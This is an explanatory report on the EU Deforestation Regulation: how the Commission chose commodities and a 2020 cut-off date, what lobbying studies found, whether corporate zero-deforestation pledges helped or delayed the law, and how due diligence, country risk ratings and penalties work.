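| Palm oil | 67,662 | 5,013 | 0.07 |
| Soy | 65,428 | 11,133 | 0.17 |
| Beef | 9,976 | 4,304 | 0.43 |
| Cocoa | 15,032 | 7,421 | 0.49 |
| Coffee | 13,968 | 8,060 | 0.58 |
| Maize | 3,221 | 2,834 | 0.88 |
| Rubber | 6,831 | 17,064 | 2.50 |

The Commission left out maize and rubber on the basis of these figures. But the calculation was skewed against including rubber, because the import figure covers the whole customs chapter, including synthetic rubber and finished goods such as tyres. Much of that €17 billion therefore did not come from rubber trees.

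Derived products were harder to decide on. Palm oil alone goes into snacks, cosmetics, medicines and animal feed, and the Commission said that listing every such product was beyond the capacity of the impact assessment. It chose to start with the main traded forms of each commodity and expand the list later, which initially excluded products such as chicken raised on soy. Nearly all the environmental groups wanted every derived product covered from the start, and so did COCERAL, FEDIOL and FEFAC, the European associations for grain traders, vegetable oil processors and animal feed makers. Businesses said repeatedly that a partial list would complicate compliance.

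Parliament had asked for a cut-off date of 2015 at the latest, the European Cocoa Association had asked for 2018, and the feed makers' own soy guidelines used 2020. Most agreed that the date shouldn't be in the future, because landowners might rush to clear forest before it arrived. The Commission chose 2020, which matched the missed international deadlines and kept nearly all existing farmland eligible. Detailed monthly satellite images of tropical forests were also freely available from that year. The drawback was that anyone who had cleared forest between 2015 and 2020 could keep selling to the EU.

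### How much forest the law was supposed to save

The Commission forecast that without a law, EU consumption and production of the six commodities would cause 248,000 hectares of deforestation a year by 2030. It expected its preferred option to prevent at least 29% of that, or 71,920 hectares a year. It valued the avoided emissions at €3.2 billion a year, based on €100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and estimated annual costs to companies of between €158 million and €2.35 billion.

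The 29% is an assumption based on a trade study, which estimated that the Timber Regulation kept out between 12% and 29% of illegal timber. The Commission used the top of that range as the minimum for the new law because it considered the old law's weaknesses fixed. If the new law kept out only 12%, the same calculation would give benefits of about €1.3 billion, less than the highest cost estimate.

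The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews impact assessments before a proposal can go ahead, rejected the first draft of the assessment on 7 May 2021. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), its objections included that the draft made poor use of lessons from the Timber Regulation and did not make clear how much the law could reduce deforestation worldwide. The Board also wanted an analysis of whether trade would move elsewhere.

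The Commission added a chapter on that risk and resubmitted the assessment. In July the Board approved it "with reservations", noting that the scores for the options still lacked a clear justification and questioning the method behind the estimated benefits. The Commission added further explanations but kept the 29% figure. The claim that benefits would clearly exceed costs depends on that figure, although the case for a binding law over voluntary measures does not.

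### Who got what they wanted by November 2021

The Commission published its proposal on 17 November 2021. WWF's *EU deforestation law proposal* (2021) called it a strong start with loopholes to close, and Greenpeace (2022) considered it a sound but partial answer. The proposed law was mandatory and included a ban, as environmental groups had wanted, but it covered only six commodities and left out savannas, wetlands and other natural land.

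Stevens used this outcome to test the plausibility of a theory that the Commission needs different things from lobbyists at different stages. According to the theory, the Commission wants to look responsive to the public while it is deciding which problems to take up, so it needs evidence of political support. Once it starts drafting, it wants to look competent, so it needs technical, legal and economic information. Groups that apply public pressure should therefore do better at the first stage, and groups that supply expertise at the second.

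To see whether the case fitted, Stevens selected five environmental groups that wanted a law and five business groups with strong reservations, all with similar numbers of staff. Stevens drew on news coverage from January 2019 to January 2022, the groups' own papers and six interviews, three with each side. Stevens classified each group's arguments as pressure or expertise, then compared what the group had asked for with what the Commission did.

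In the first stage, the environmental groups relied on polls, press releases and friendly members of Parliament, and rarely discussed technical details. The business groups became active only a few months before the law entered the Commission's work programme. They argued that it might overlap with existing EU law or break world trade rules, but failed to stop it.

Industry groups did better once drafting began. They mostly worked alone and contacted officials directly, warning of supply shortages and heavy paperwork. The tyre makers' association was among those that objected to disproportionate burdens, and the Commission left out rubber. Environmental groups submitted scientific evidence at this stage but put most of their effort into the mass consultation campaign. The Commission used arguments close to industry's to explain why it had not covered other ecosystems, calling a wider scope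 "premature" given "the lack of practical experience".

The pattern fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. All the environmental groups relied mainly on pressure and all the business groups mainly on expertise, so it is impossible to tell whether the method or the type of group made the difference. Regulators may also find it easier to start with a narrow law. Stevens calls the study a "plausibility probe" and measures success, meaning whether a group got what it wanted, without claiming that its lobbying was the cause.

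Stevens also judges each stage rather coarsely. He or she records environmental groups as losing the drafting stage, although the Commission had adopted mandatory due diligence and a test stricter than legality, and counts industry as the winner, even though some major trade associations had asked for more products to be covered. The study also ends with the proposal, before Parliament and the Council changed it.

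### What Parliament and the Council changed

The Council settled its position on 28 June 2022, according to Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2022). Parliament followed on 13 September. Christophe Hansen, a centre-right member from Luxembourg, led its work. Parliament mostly wanted to widen the law. Negotiators reached a deal on 6 December.

| Issue | Commission proposal, 2021 | Parliament's position, 2022 | Adopted law, 2023 |
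|---|---|---|---|
| Commodities | Cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, soy, wood | Add rubber, maize, pigs, poultry, sheep and goats | Rubber added; maize left for review |
| Other products | Main traded forms, including chocolate, leather and furniture | Add charcoal and printed paper, among others | Both added, with some palm oil derivatives |
| Land | Forests | Add other wooded land | Forests only; other wooded land and other ecosystems left for review |
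| Cut-off date | 31 December 2020 | 31 December 2019 | 31 December 2020 |
| Banks and other financial institutions | Not covered | Covered | Not covered; left for review |

Parliament therefore won back some of what environmental groups had lost to industry during the drafting. Stevens lists six omissions that had disappointed these groups: poultry, maize, rubber, palm oil derivatives, charcoal and printed paper. The adopted law covers rubber, charcoal, printed paper and some palm oil derivatives. Its recitals (the introductory paragraphs) still contain the EU's forecast for the original six commodities, although the law now covers seven.

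The Council succeeded in narrowing the definition of forest degradation. The proposal had included unsustainable logging, but the Council wanted to count only the conversion of primary forest, meaning forest with no clear signs of human activity, into plantations or other wooded land. The final definition also protects forest that has regrown naturally, as Parliament wanted. It still counts only conversion, so heavy logging of a natural forest is not degradation under the law if the company lets the forest grow back.

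Parliament wanted companies to check goods against international human rights standards, including the rights of indigenous peoples. The adopted text requires them to check human rights and indigenous peoples' consent only as far as the producing country's laws protect them.

The review clauses postponed the hardest arguments about what the law should cover. Within a year of the law's entry into force, the Commission had to consider adding other wooded land. Within two years, it had to consider adding other ecosystems, further commodities and financial institutions. None of these reviews committed the EU to expanding the law.

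Berning, Garrett and Sotirov, in *How Does the EU's Pluralistic Institutional System Influence Policy Change?*, studied the whole process through documents, interviews and their own observation. They concluded that no one got everything they wanted in the final compromise, but that environmentally minded decision-makers had led the process and secured ambitious standards. Their study is a better guide to the adopted law than Stevens's result for the proposal, because it covers the negotiations that put rubber back in the law.

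Parliament approved the deal on 19 April 2023 by 552 votes to 44, with 43 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 16 May. Representatives of both institutions signed the Regulation on 31 May, and it entered into force about a month later.

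## What the pledges contributed to the law

In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2023), lawmakers recall that the New York Declaration called on companies to remove deforestation from farm goods by 2020, "a goal that was not achieved". The pledges may still have helped bring about the law. They may have made "deforestation-free" a recognised standard, stricter than requiring only that goods be legal, and they may have supplied practical tools such as cut-off dates and farm maps. They also left some companies with costs that their rivals avoided, so the companies that paid had a reason to want a law. The failure of the pledges also gave lawmakers an argument for mandatory rules.

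An opposite theory is that voluntary pledges discourage legislation by making it seem unnecessary. On that view, the EU adopted its law despite the pledges, and later than it would have without them.

### What 104 documents show

In *Hardening corporate accountability in commodity supply chains*, Berning and Sotirov (2023), of the University of Freiburg, traced the policy that led to the law from the early 1990s to the Commission's proposal in November 2021. They analysed 104 documents, including Commission papers, parliamentary resolutions, campaigners' reports and minutes of expert groups.

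After governments repeatedly failed to agree on a binding forest treaty in the 1990s, campaigners and timber companies set up private certification schemes such as the Forest Stewardship Council. Similar schemes followed for palm oil, soy and coffee, and then companies made pledges. Customers and campaigners could demand explanations from a company that broke its commitments, or stop buying from it, but no authority could fine it. From 2003 the EU added legal rules for timber, and in 2021 it proposed extending them to farm goods.

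Berning and Sotirov conclude that lawmakers learned from what they saw as the failures of certification and pledges, and from their experience with the timber rules, at a time when the politics were favourable. Their study is good evidence of the reasons lawmakers gave but weaker evidence of why they acted, because officials who want a law for other reasons will also cite past failures. The study's definition of learning doesn't separate stated reasons from actual ones, since it treats a policy change in response to experience as the sign of learning.

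Sotirov himself has since co-written an abstract with Cashore, *Brussels Effect or Political Contestations?*, that seems to contradict the finding. They write that the EU adopted the Regulation "without learning from the previous policy ineffectiveness" of its timber rules, which they blame on member states' differing priorities, limited capacity and mistrust of tropical imports. Both findings could be right if lawmakers fixed the legal text but did not address most of these problems.

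### The EU Timber Regulation

The Deforestation Regulation's closest legal predecessor is a law on illegal logging, not a company pledge. In 2003 the EU adopted the Forest Law Enforcement, Governance and Trade (FLEGT) action plan, under which it offered voluntary agreements to countries that exported timber. A country that joined had to build a national system for checking that its timber was legal, and could then license the timber that passed. The agreement became binding once both sides ratified it.

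The EU Timber Regulation followed in 2010. It banned illegally harvested wood from the EU market and required companies that first sold wood there to carry out due diligence. Companies further along the chain only had to keep records of their suppliers and customers. Timber with a FLEGT licence needed no further check. The law treated European and imported wood alike, which helped it comply with world trade rules. It let each producing country define what was legal, to respect that country's sovereignty.

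The agreements were slow and costly to negotiate. By 2023, 15 countries were negotiating or implementing one, but only Indonesia had reached the licensing stage. Russia, Ukraine and Brazil, which all had a high risk of illegal logging, never entered negotiations. The Commission also found that some timber from the partner countries was going to China instead.

Enforcement of the Timber Regulation was patchy. Companies had to reduce the risk of illegality to a "negligible" level, a term so subjective that authorities often struggled to prove a violation in court. The number of checks and the size of penalties varied widely between member states, and illegal timber could enter through those with little or no enforcement, mainly in southern and eastern Europe. Smaller importers often didn't know what the law required. Others reportedly avoided due diligence by setting up front companies.

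The Commission nevertheless decided to build on this model, and most of its changes respond to a known weakness.

| Feature | Timber Regulation | Deforestation Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Legal in the producing country | Legal and deforestation-free |
| Cut-off date | None | 31 December 2020 |
| Due diligence | Required | Required, with a statement filed in an EU system and the location of the plot |
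| "Negligible" risk | Left vague | Defined |
| Inspections | Numbers varied by country | Minimum levels based on risk |
| Private monitoring organisations | Could run a company's due diligence system | Dropped |
| FLEGT licence | Exempted timber from due diligence | Proves legality only |
| Exports from the EU | Not covered | Covered |

The Commission also wanted large traders to have the same duties as importers, partly to close the front-company loophole. Lawmakers retreated from this in a 2025 amendment, under which only the first company to buy from the importer has to collect and keep the reference numbers of due diligence statements.

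The regulation took most of its legal mechanisms from the EU's earlier timber rules. But those rules lacked three measures that Brazil's soy and cattle buyers had been using for more than ten years: a ban on goods from legally cleared land, a cut-off date for clearing, and a requirement to locate the plot where the goods were produced.

### A standard stricter than legality

Brazil's soy traders showed that buyers could apply a stricter test than legality to a large export industry without waiting for the producing country to change its laws. They refused soy from cleared land even where Brazilian law allowed the clearing. The EU's timber rules required only that timber be legal, because the EU didn't want to overrule other countries' forest laws, a concern the traders didn't have. By 2014 dozens of governments had endorsed the goal of eliminating deforestation from the production of all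 farm commodities, in a declaration that the Regulation's preamble now cites.

The pledges probably made a legal ban seem less radical, though nobody has measured by how much. They don't explain why the Commission chose one, because its reasons for going beyond legality didn't depend on any company having made a pledge. One reason, according to Berning and Sotirov, was that the Commission had concluded from its timber rules that "focusing solely on legality of timber was not sufficient".

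The pledges also contributed little to the wording of the standard. Most relied on High Conservation Value site visits, whereas the Commission adapted a UN definition.

### Dates, maps and satellites

Of the law's tools, the cut-off date most clearly came from the private sector. Buyers needed a date because much of the world's farmland was once forest, and a ban without one would have disqualified far too much of it. The feed makers' soy guidelines already used 2020 when the Commission chose the end of that year.

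The Commission took the idea of a cut-off date from the pledges but chose a later, less strict one. The Soy Moratorium's cut-off was July 2008, so a trader following it would refuse soy from Amazon land that a farmer had legally cleared in 2015, but the Regulation allows that soy into the EU.

The pledges contributed less to the Regulation's approach to farm mapping. The soy and cattle agreements showed that buyers could check thousands of properties against satellite maps before paying, but the Brazilian state had supplied both the property registry and the deforestation maps used for cattle. Pledges hadn't produced anything comparable in Côte d'Ivoire, where even the largest cocoa exporters bought all their beans through intermediaries. Berning and Sotirov attribute the Regulation's location requirement to the trouble authorities had enforcing the timber rules, and don't trace it to the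 pledges.

The glossary of the European Commission's impact assessment includes the Accountability Framework initiative, which publishes guidance on how companies should write and carry out their pledges. This shows that the Commission's officials knew of the initiative, but not that it influenced the law.

### Why a certificate is not enough

Most pledges relied on certification to verify compliance, and many companies hoped the Regulation would too. *Voluntary sustainability standards to cope with the new European Union regulation* (Cosimo, Masiero and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that certification schemes cover 26–45% of the world's coffee land and 23–38% of its cocoa land. Trade associations and the main palm oil scheme argued that credible schemes already had audits, traceability and rules against deforestation, and deserved more recognition in the law.

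A cocoa certificate is evidence that a farm, or a group of farms, met the scheme's standard when an auditor checked. The regulation requires an importer to establish that the particular beans it buys came from known plots, that nobody cleared forest there after 2020, and that the farmers obeyed the relevant local laws. A scheme may define forest differently from the regulation or check fewer laws. If it allows certified beans to mix with others, the certificate can't show where a particular shipment came from.

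The importer may therefore use the certificate as evidence when assessing risk, alongside satellite images and other records, but remains legally responsible for the result. If a certificate were enough on its own, the law would be only as strict as the scheme and its auditors. Berning and Sotirov also point out that handing checks to private auditors weakens the state's control over companies.

Cosimo and colleagues compared the published rules of five major schemes with 24 indicators, based on the Regulation's requirements and added questions about the schemes' reliability. The schemes covered most of the indicators at least partly. But they lacked a comprehensive ban on deforestation and forest degradation, covered the relevant laws unevenly, and had weaknesses in how they checked compliance. They conclude that schemes can be part of a due diligence system but can't prove compliance.

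The study tested the schemes' written rules, and results in practice may be worse. Earlier research reviewed in the study gives mixed and limited evidence that certification reduces deforestation. The overlap is also not good evidence that the law copied the schemes, because by then the law could have influenced them. For example, the main palm oil scheme had compared its standard with the Regulation in 2023 to find the differences.

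National authorities are still deciding how much weight to give certificates. At a meeting in August 2026, certification schemes asked them what evidence they would find credible and when importers would need to do further checks (European Forest Institute, 2026). Recent guidance suggests that importers may not need detailed information on legality if they first establish that the risk is low. The schemes asked whether their audit reports could help establish this, and the authorities acknowledged that the question was unresolved. If the authorities agree that the reports can help, certification will regain some of the role it lost in 2021.

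### Companies with costs that rivals avoided

A law makes companies without pledges pay for checks too, which ends the free-riding the Commission complained about. Berning and Sotirov found that the coalition for stricter rules included businesses hoping that their competitors would face the same requirements.

The study also found businesses that wanted protection from competitors, or expected the law to improve their profits or reputation. A company can have any of these motives without having made a pledge. The study doesn't count the companies in each group or test whether those with pledges lobbied harder, so it can't show that the pledges created the support.

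Spending on voluntary measures can also turn an industry against a law. The European paper industry's association, Cepi, argued that the Timber Regulation and certification "sufficiently address the risk" of deforestation from wood. It wanted better enforcement and more recognition for certificates. Other companies that had paid for certification wanted the new law to accept it as proof of compliance, but the Commission refused. The free-riding argument helps explain why some businesses backed a law, but the companies that acted early did not determine its terms.

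### Failure as an argument

Lawmakers' own documents best support the view that the pledges contributed to the law by falling short. In September 2020, an assessment for the European Parliament (2020) found that action so far, at various levels, had done little to reduce forest loss. A month later, Parliament formally asked for a law. The Commission cited "abundant literature" on the shortcomings of certification in its impact assessment, and said in its proposal that binding options would be more effective than voluntary ones. The preamble to the 2023 law mentions the missed goal.

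The 2020 deadline made the pledges' failure unusually easy to use as an argument for the law. Hundreds of companies had set that deadline, or joined a group that had, and it arrived while the Commission was drafting the regulation. Without a date, they could have kept saying that they were still working toward their goals.

But governments failed as well as companies. They had set the UN target of halting deforestation by 2020, which the preamble also cites, and missed it. The Commission had started to consider new measures by 2019, before the deadline passed. The missed goal made a law easier to justify, but the European elections and the Green Deal do more to explain its timing.

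The failure of voluntary pledges evidently leads to regulation only if a government is willing to act on it. Cosimo and colleagues note that the United States and the United Kingdom, like the EU, have endorsed policies to regulate their markets, but that China, the largest importer of tropical deforestation, isn't inclined to do so.

### How promises can keep laws away

Companies may regulate themselves to avoid government regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether this works through experiments on voters, government officials, and activists recruited with help from Audubon, an American bird conservation group. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

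Malhotra argued in an article for Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2019) that by going beyond what the law requires, companies signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are dealing with the problem and that burdensome rules are unnecessary. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an article in the *Review of Economic Studies*, reaches a related result with a mathematical model of self-regulation, boycotts and public regulation. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

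It is also possible that public support for a law rises once companies have adopted a practice voluntarily. Dana and Nadler (2019) present this as the competing hypothesis in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, with sustainable forestry among their examples.

The pre-emption theory predicts weak demand for a deforestation law while the pledges looked credible, especially in industries where nearly every company had joined. If the pledges instead helped make the law possible, it should contain measures that companies had tried first, and companies with pledges should have been among its supporters. Under both theories, a law could follow once the pledges had visibly failed, so its arrival after 2020 doesn't favour either one.

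Comparing industries gives some evidence against pre-emption, the idea that pledges shield an industry from regulation. Companies with some deforestation policy handled 65% of the world's palm oil but only 11% of its beef, so pre-emption should have made palm oil harder to regulate. The Regulation covers both. It also covers soy, even though the Soy Moratorium's members bought about 90% of the Amazon's crop. But a single law covering seven commodities is a poor test, and the Commission chose them largely by comparing forest loss with the value of trade, not by who had pledged.

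Low participation may be why any protection the pledges gave companies from regulation didn't last. In 2016 only about a fifth of the 250 companies in Forest 500 had a zero-deforestation pledge, far short of the industry-wide programmes that worked best in the experiments. Malhotra and his co-authors also think their results show the limits of the strategy. And an experiment that tells people about a new voluntary programme can't show how they will feel ten years later, when the companies have missed their target.

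### Did the pledges delay the law?

Judging by the dates, the pledges could have delayed the law by a decade. The Commission published a policy paper on deforestation in 2008, and held conferences and commissioned studies from 2011, but didn't propose a law until 2021. The Consumer Goods Forum's promise covered almost the same period, from 2010 to 2020. In 2014 and 2015 European governments signed voluntary declarations with a 2020 goal, which gave them a reason to wait and see.

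But a delay of a full ten years is hard to believe. It assumes that the EU was ready in about 2011 to ban goods from legally cleared land, when it had just decided that even its timber rules should cover only illegally harvested wood. The Timber Regulation was new, and nobody yet knew how well it would work. Detailed monthly satellite images of the tropics became freely available only in 2020. Private schemes also don't always prevent legislation. Forest certification was well established by 2010, and the EU still passed the Timber Regulation. A delay of four or five years is more plausible, though still unproven. It would run from the declarations of 2014 and 2015 to December 2019, when EU governments jointly backed work on new measures.

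The Commission expected the law to prevent about 72,000 hectares of deforestation a year by 2030. If the pledges delayed the law by five years, the delay would have allowed roughly 360,000 hectares of deforestation, or about 150,000 if the law worked only as well as the lowest estimate for the Timber Regulation. The Soy Moratorium alone is estimated to have saved between 0.9 million and 2.7 million hectares in its first ten years. These numbers are all uncertain, but they suggest that the pledges could have saved more forest than the delay lost, although the EU could have had both the pledges and an earlier law.

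Berning and Sotirov relied mainly on documents that institutions and interest groups had written to argue a position or put it on record. The Commission's internal files from 2011 to 2018 may contain better evidence and might show whether officials set aside a binding option because companies had promised to act. Researchers could also check whether governments that signed the Amsterdam Declaration asked for a law earlier or later than similar governments that didn't sign, and whether companies with pledges lobbied differently from rivals without them in the same industry.

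Researchers could also run an experiment in which they tell one group of European officials about a new industry pledge, a second group about a pledge whose deadline the companies had missed, and a third group about neither. If the second group wanted a law more than the third did, that would be evidence that broken pledges increase support for regulation.

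## How the Regulation works, step by step

From 30 December 2026, a company can sell a listed product in the EU, or export it from the EU, only if the product meets three conditions. It must be deforestation-free. Its producers must have followed the relevant laws of the country of production. It must also be covered by a due diligence statement or, for some small producers, a simplified declaration. Even coffee from a century-old farm needs a statement or declaration.

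The European Parliament and Council rewrote many of the Regulation's duties in *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (2025). The European Commission explains how it interprets the amended law in its *Draft Commission Notice on the Guidance Document for Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) and its longer *Frequently Asked Questions Implementation of the EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026). The final guidance appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 20 July, according to MLex's *New EU deforestation guidance clarifies due diligence, product scope rules* (2026). Neither the guidance nor the FAQ is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

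### Forest, deforestation and degradation

The European Union bases its definition of forest on the UN's and defines it as land of more than half a hectare with trees taller than 5 metres and canopy cover of more than 10%. Land also counts if its trees can still grow to that height and cover, as in a young forest. Land in mainly agricultural or urban use doesn't count, even if trees cover it. This excludes oil palm plantations, orchards and farms that grow crops such as coffee under shade trees.

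Under the Regulation, deforestation means the conversion of forest to agricultural use, "whether human-induced or not". If a wildfire destroys a forest and a farmer then plants cocoa there, the land counts as deforested even though nobody felled a tree. Clearing forest for a road or a housing estate doesn't count as deforestation.

A product is deforestation-free if the commodity in it comes from land that has not been deforested since 31 December 2020. For beef, the test also covers soy and other listed products that the cattle ate.

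Wood has to pass an additional test, because a timber plantation isn't agricultural use. Without that test, a company could replace a natural forest with rows of eucalyptus and sell the wood as deforestation-free. The law therefore also bars wood if harvesting it caused forest degradation after 2020, which means either of these changes:

- Primary or naturally regenerating forest becomes plantation forest or other wooded land.
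- Primary forest becomes planted forest.

Plantation forest is intensively managed, with one or two species of the same age planted at regular spacing. Other wooded land has either tree canopy cover of 5 to 10%, which is too sparse for a forest, or a mix of shrubs and trees covering more than 10%.

### What counts as legal

The legality condition covers laws on land use rights, environmental protection, forest management, third parties' rights, labour rights, human rights, the consent of indigenous peoples, tax, anti-corruption, trade and customs. These laws count only to the extent that they concern the legal status of the area where the commodity was produced. That limit is hard to apply to areas such as labour law, and companies have asked the Commission to explain it. The Commission has answered that importers should collect evidence in proportion to the risk and need detailed documents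 only for riskier supply chains.

### Which goods and which companies

The Regulation lists the products it covers by customs code. On 13 July 2026 the European Commission adopted a change to this list in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2026 amending Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026). Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, or four if either asked for more time.

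For a product with several ingredients, the importer checks only the commodity the law lists the product under. A chocolate bar is listed under cocoa, so its importer has to trace the cocoa powder and cocoa butter but not the palm oil. A chocolate factory in the EU that imports palm oil directly does have to trace it, which gives foreign chocolate makers a small advantage.

Goods grown before 29 June 2023 are exempt, as are cattle products from animals born before that date. Listed goods that reach the EU market before the law applies to their importer are also exempt, and stay exempt as they move along the supply chain. Most small importers have until 30 June 2027, so a large supermarket can lawfully sell chocolate made from cocoa that a small importer brought in without a statement in spring 2027. Timber has separate transitional rules, and some older stock stays under the EU Timber Regulation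 until the end of 2029.

The operator is generally whoever the customs declaration names as importer. If that company has no base in the EU, the first EU company to sell the goods takes on an operator's duties as well, so European inspectors can always reach someone responsible. A consumer who orders coffee from a foreign website is never the operator, even if the customs declaration names them as the importer.

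Companies further along the supply chain mainly have to keep records of their suppliers and business customers for five years. Large ones must also register in the EU's information system. If they receive well-founded evidence that a product breaks the rules, they can't sell it until they have verified that the operator did its checks and found no more than a negligible risk.

Farmers outside the EU have no direct duties unless they place their own goods on the EU market, but in practice they have to supply most of the information.

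### Collecting the information

The importer starts due diligence by recording what each product is, its weight, the country of production, when and where the commodity was produced, and the names and addresses of suppliers and business customers. It also needs "adequately conclusive and verifiable" information showing that the goods are deforestation-free and legal. It keeps all this for five years.

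The location is the hardest part. The importer needs the latitude and longitude of every plot, to six decimal places. One point is enough for a plot of up to four hectares, but a larger plot requires a polygon, a series of points tracing the boundary. For cattle, the importer needs a point for every place they were kept. This addresses the gap in the Brazilian meatpackers' pledges, under which the companies checked only the last ranch.

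A farmer can record coordinates on a mobile phone without network coverage, as long as the phone has a satellite signal. Coordinates with six decimal places specify a location to within about 11 centimetres, far finer than an ordinary phone can measure.

The importer can use coordinates from a cooperative, a certification body or a government database, but remains legally responsible if they are wrong.

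### Assessing and reducing the risk

The importer then has to decide whether the file is believable. The law lists fourteen criteria for this risk assessment. Some concern the place, such as how much forest it has, how fast that forest is disappearing, and whether indigenous peoples claim the land. Others concern problems that make evidence from the country less reliable, such as corruption, forged documents and weak law enforcement. The importer also considers how complicated the supply chain is, whether someone could have mixed in goods of unknown origin, and whether any company in the chain has broken the rules before. It can take certificates into account, but they aren't sufficient on their own.

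If goods come from several plots, the importer must assess each one. An average across the shipment won't do.

The importer can go ahead only if the risk is "negligible", meaning that after a full assessment the goods show "no cause for concern". Applying this standard requires judgement, but the standard is demanding because any unanswered question about a plot is a cause for concern.

If the risk is more than negligible, the importer has to reduce it before selling the goods. It can ask for more documents, commission an independent survey or audit, or help its suppliers to comply, for example by paying for training or farm mapping. If the risk still isn't negligible after that, the importer can't place the goods on the market.

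The importer must document its assessments and review them at least once a year. Large companies must also appoint a compliance officer at management level, have an independent auditor check their procedures, and publish an annual report on their due diligence.

### The statement and its number

Once satisfied, the importer files a due diligence statement in the EU's information system. The statement includes the plot coordinates and a declaration that the importer carried out due diligence and found no or only negligible risk. By filing it, the importer takes legal responsibility for the product. One statement can cover several shipments.

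The system issues a reference number, which the importer passes to its customers. Whoever files the customs declaration gives customs the number before the goods can enter the EU. Having a number means that someone filed a statement, but an official may not have checked it.

Small farmers and foresters established in a low-risk country have a lighter procedure if they sell or export goods they produced there themselves. They file a single simplified declaration with an estimate of their annual quantity, and can give a postal address instead of coordinates if it clearly corresponds to the land. This mostly helps producers inside the EU, because a coffee farmer who sells to a cooperative outside the EU, for example, usually isn't the one placing the coffee on the EU market.

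### Sorting countries by risk

Under country benchmarking, the Commission classifies countries, or parts of them, as low, standard or high risk. It looks mainly at the rate of deforestation and forest degradation, how fast farmland for the seven commodities is expanding, and production trends. It may also consider a country's laws and how well the government enforces them. Before moving a country to another category, the Commission has to notify the country's government and give it time to respond.

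| Risk level | What an importer does | Minimum share of companies inspected each year |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Collects the information, including coordinates, but normally skips risk assessment and mitigation | 1% |
| Standard | Carries out full due diligence | 3% |
| High | Carries out full due diligence | 9%, plus 9% of the quantity of each product |

The first list, from May 2025, put only Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia in the high-risk group. Brazil, Indonesia and Côte d'Ivoire were rated standard risk. The European Commission acknowledges that more countries were rated low risk than it had expected in its original impact assessment, but calculates that the countries not rated low risk account for 95% of global forest loss.

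To use the simplified procedure, an importer first has to establish that everything in the shipment came from low-risk countries, considering how complex the supply chain is and whether goods from riskier places could have got in. Without this check, a trader could send beans from a riskier country across a border and relabel them. If the importer learns of a possible violation, it has to do the full assessment and tell the authorities.

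The benchmark measures only the risk of deforestation. A country with little forest left to clear can be rated low risk and still have widespread land grabbing or forced labour. Goods produced illegally there remain banned, but importers don't routinely have to assess the risk of illegality.

### Customs and inspectors

Each member state names one or more authorities to enforce the law. These authorities plan their inspections around risk and normally give no warning. When they inspect an importer, they examine its due diligence system and the documents for a specific product. They may also use satellite data, test samples to find out where the product came from, or visit farms abroad if the producing country agrees.

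The minimum rates apply separately to each commodity, so a country can't make up for skipped beef inspections by doing more coffee inspections. But the rates are low. If inspectors chose companies at random, an importer buying from a standard-risk country could expect an inspection about once every 33 years. Risk-based selection should mean more frequent inspections for the companies most likely to break the rules and less frequent ones for the rest.

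The percentages are also shares of companies, not shipments, except under the extra quantity rule for high-risk countries. An importer with thousands of statements counts as inspected once officials have examined its system and the papers for one product. Since the 2025 amendment, large downstream companies have also counted, and officials can inspect them just by looking at their supplier and customer records. The text doesn't clearly require a separate minimum for importers. If countries can combine the two groups, they could meet part of their quota without examining any plots.

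Anyone, including campaign groups such as Mighty Earth, can send the authorities a "substantiated concern", a reasoned claim based on verifiable information. The authority must assess it and, unless national law provides otherwise, tell the sender within 30 days how it has followed up. People with a sufficient legal interest can challenge the authority's decision, or its failure to act, in court or through an administrative review.

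When goods seem especially likely to be non-compliant, authorities can suspend their sale for three working days, or 72 hours if the goods are perishable, and extend the suspension if they need more time. The Commission has until 1 December 2029 to build an electronic link that will alert customs officers to such goods and let them hold the goods at the border automatically. For the almost three years until then, customs and these authorities will have to exchange information by other means, so stopping a suspicious container will depend on how well they cooperate.

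### What the 4% figure fixes

Each member state sets its own penalties, but its maximum fine for a company must be at least 4% of that company's annual EU-wide turnover in the financial year before the decision. People often describe the penalty as a fine of 4% of turnover, but a country may set a higher maximum, and an individual fine can be below 4%.

Every member state must set its maximum fine at 4% or more of a company's EU turnover, which means at least €20 million for an importer with a turnover of €500 million there. The maximum must be higher where that is necessary to exceed the possible gain from breaking the law. The actual fine may be much lower, because it has to be proportionate to the environmental damage and the value of the goods. It must also take away whatever the company did gain, and rise for repeat offences.

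The Regulation sets no minimum fine, so fines could still vary between countries as widely as they did under the Timber Regulation. Countries must also have penalties that confiscate the goods and the revenue from them, and that exclude companies from public contracts and funding for up to 12 months. For serious or repeated violations, the penalties include a temporary ban on trading in the covered goods and loss of the simplified procedure. The Commission will publish the names of companies with final judgments against them.

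Separately from any penalty, authorities can order a company to recall goods, donate them to charity or dispose of them.

### A container of coffee with one suspect plot

Suppose a large German company imports a container of 320 sacks of unroasted coffee, 19.2 tonnes in all, in March 2027. A cooperative in a standard-risk country supplied the beans by pooling the 2026 harvest of 400 smallholders. Their farms are all smaller than four hectares and contributed an average of 48 kilograms each to the container.

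The cooperative sends a file with 400 points. The importer compares them with satellite images and finds that one farm lost tree cover in 2022.

Tree loss isn't always deforestation, so the importer has to find out what caused the loss. If the farmer felled old shade trees to replant a plot that was already a coffee farm in 2020, that isn't deforestation, because the Regulation doesn't count the land as forest. If a storm knocked down trees in a real forest and the forest is growing back, that isn't deforestation either, because nobody has converted the land to farming. But if the farmer cleared forest to plant more coffee, the ban covers everything from that plot, including beans from bushes that were there long before 2020.

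To tell these cases apart, the importer could look at sharper images from before and after the loss, ask the cooperative for dated photographs with location tags, or pay someone to visit. If the evidence shows that the land was a farm all along, the importer records this. It then files its statement for all 400 plots if everything else is in order.

The importer can't sell that farmer's beans in the EU if it confirms deforestation or still can't rule it out. Whether it can sell the rest depends on how the cooperative stored them. If the farmer's beans are still in labelled sacks, the cooperative or importer can remove them, and the importer can file a statement for the other 399 farms.

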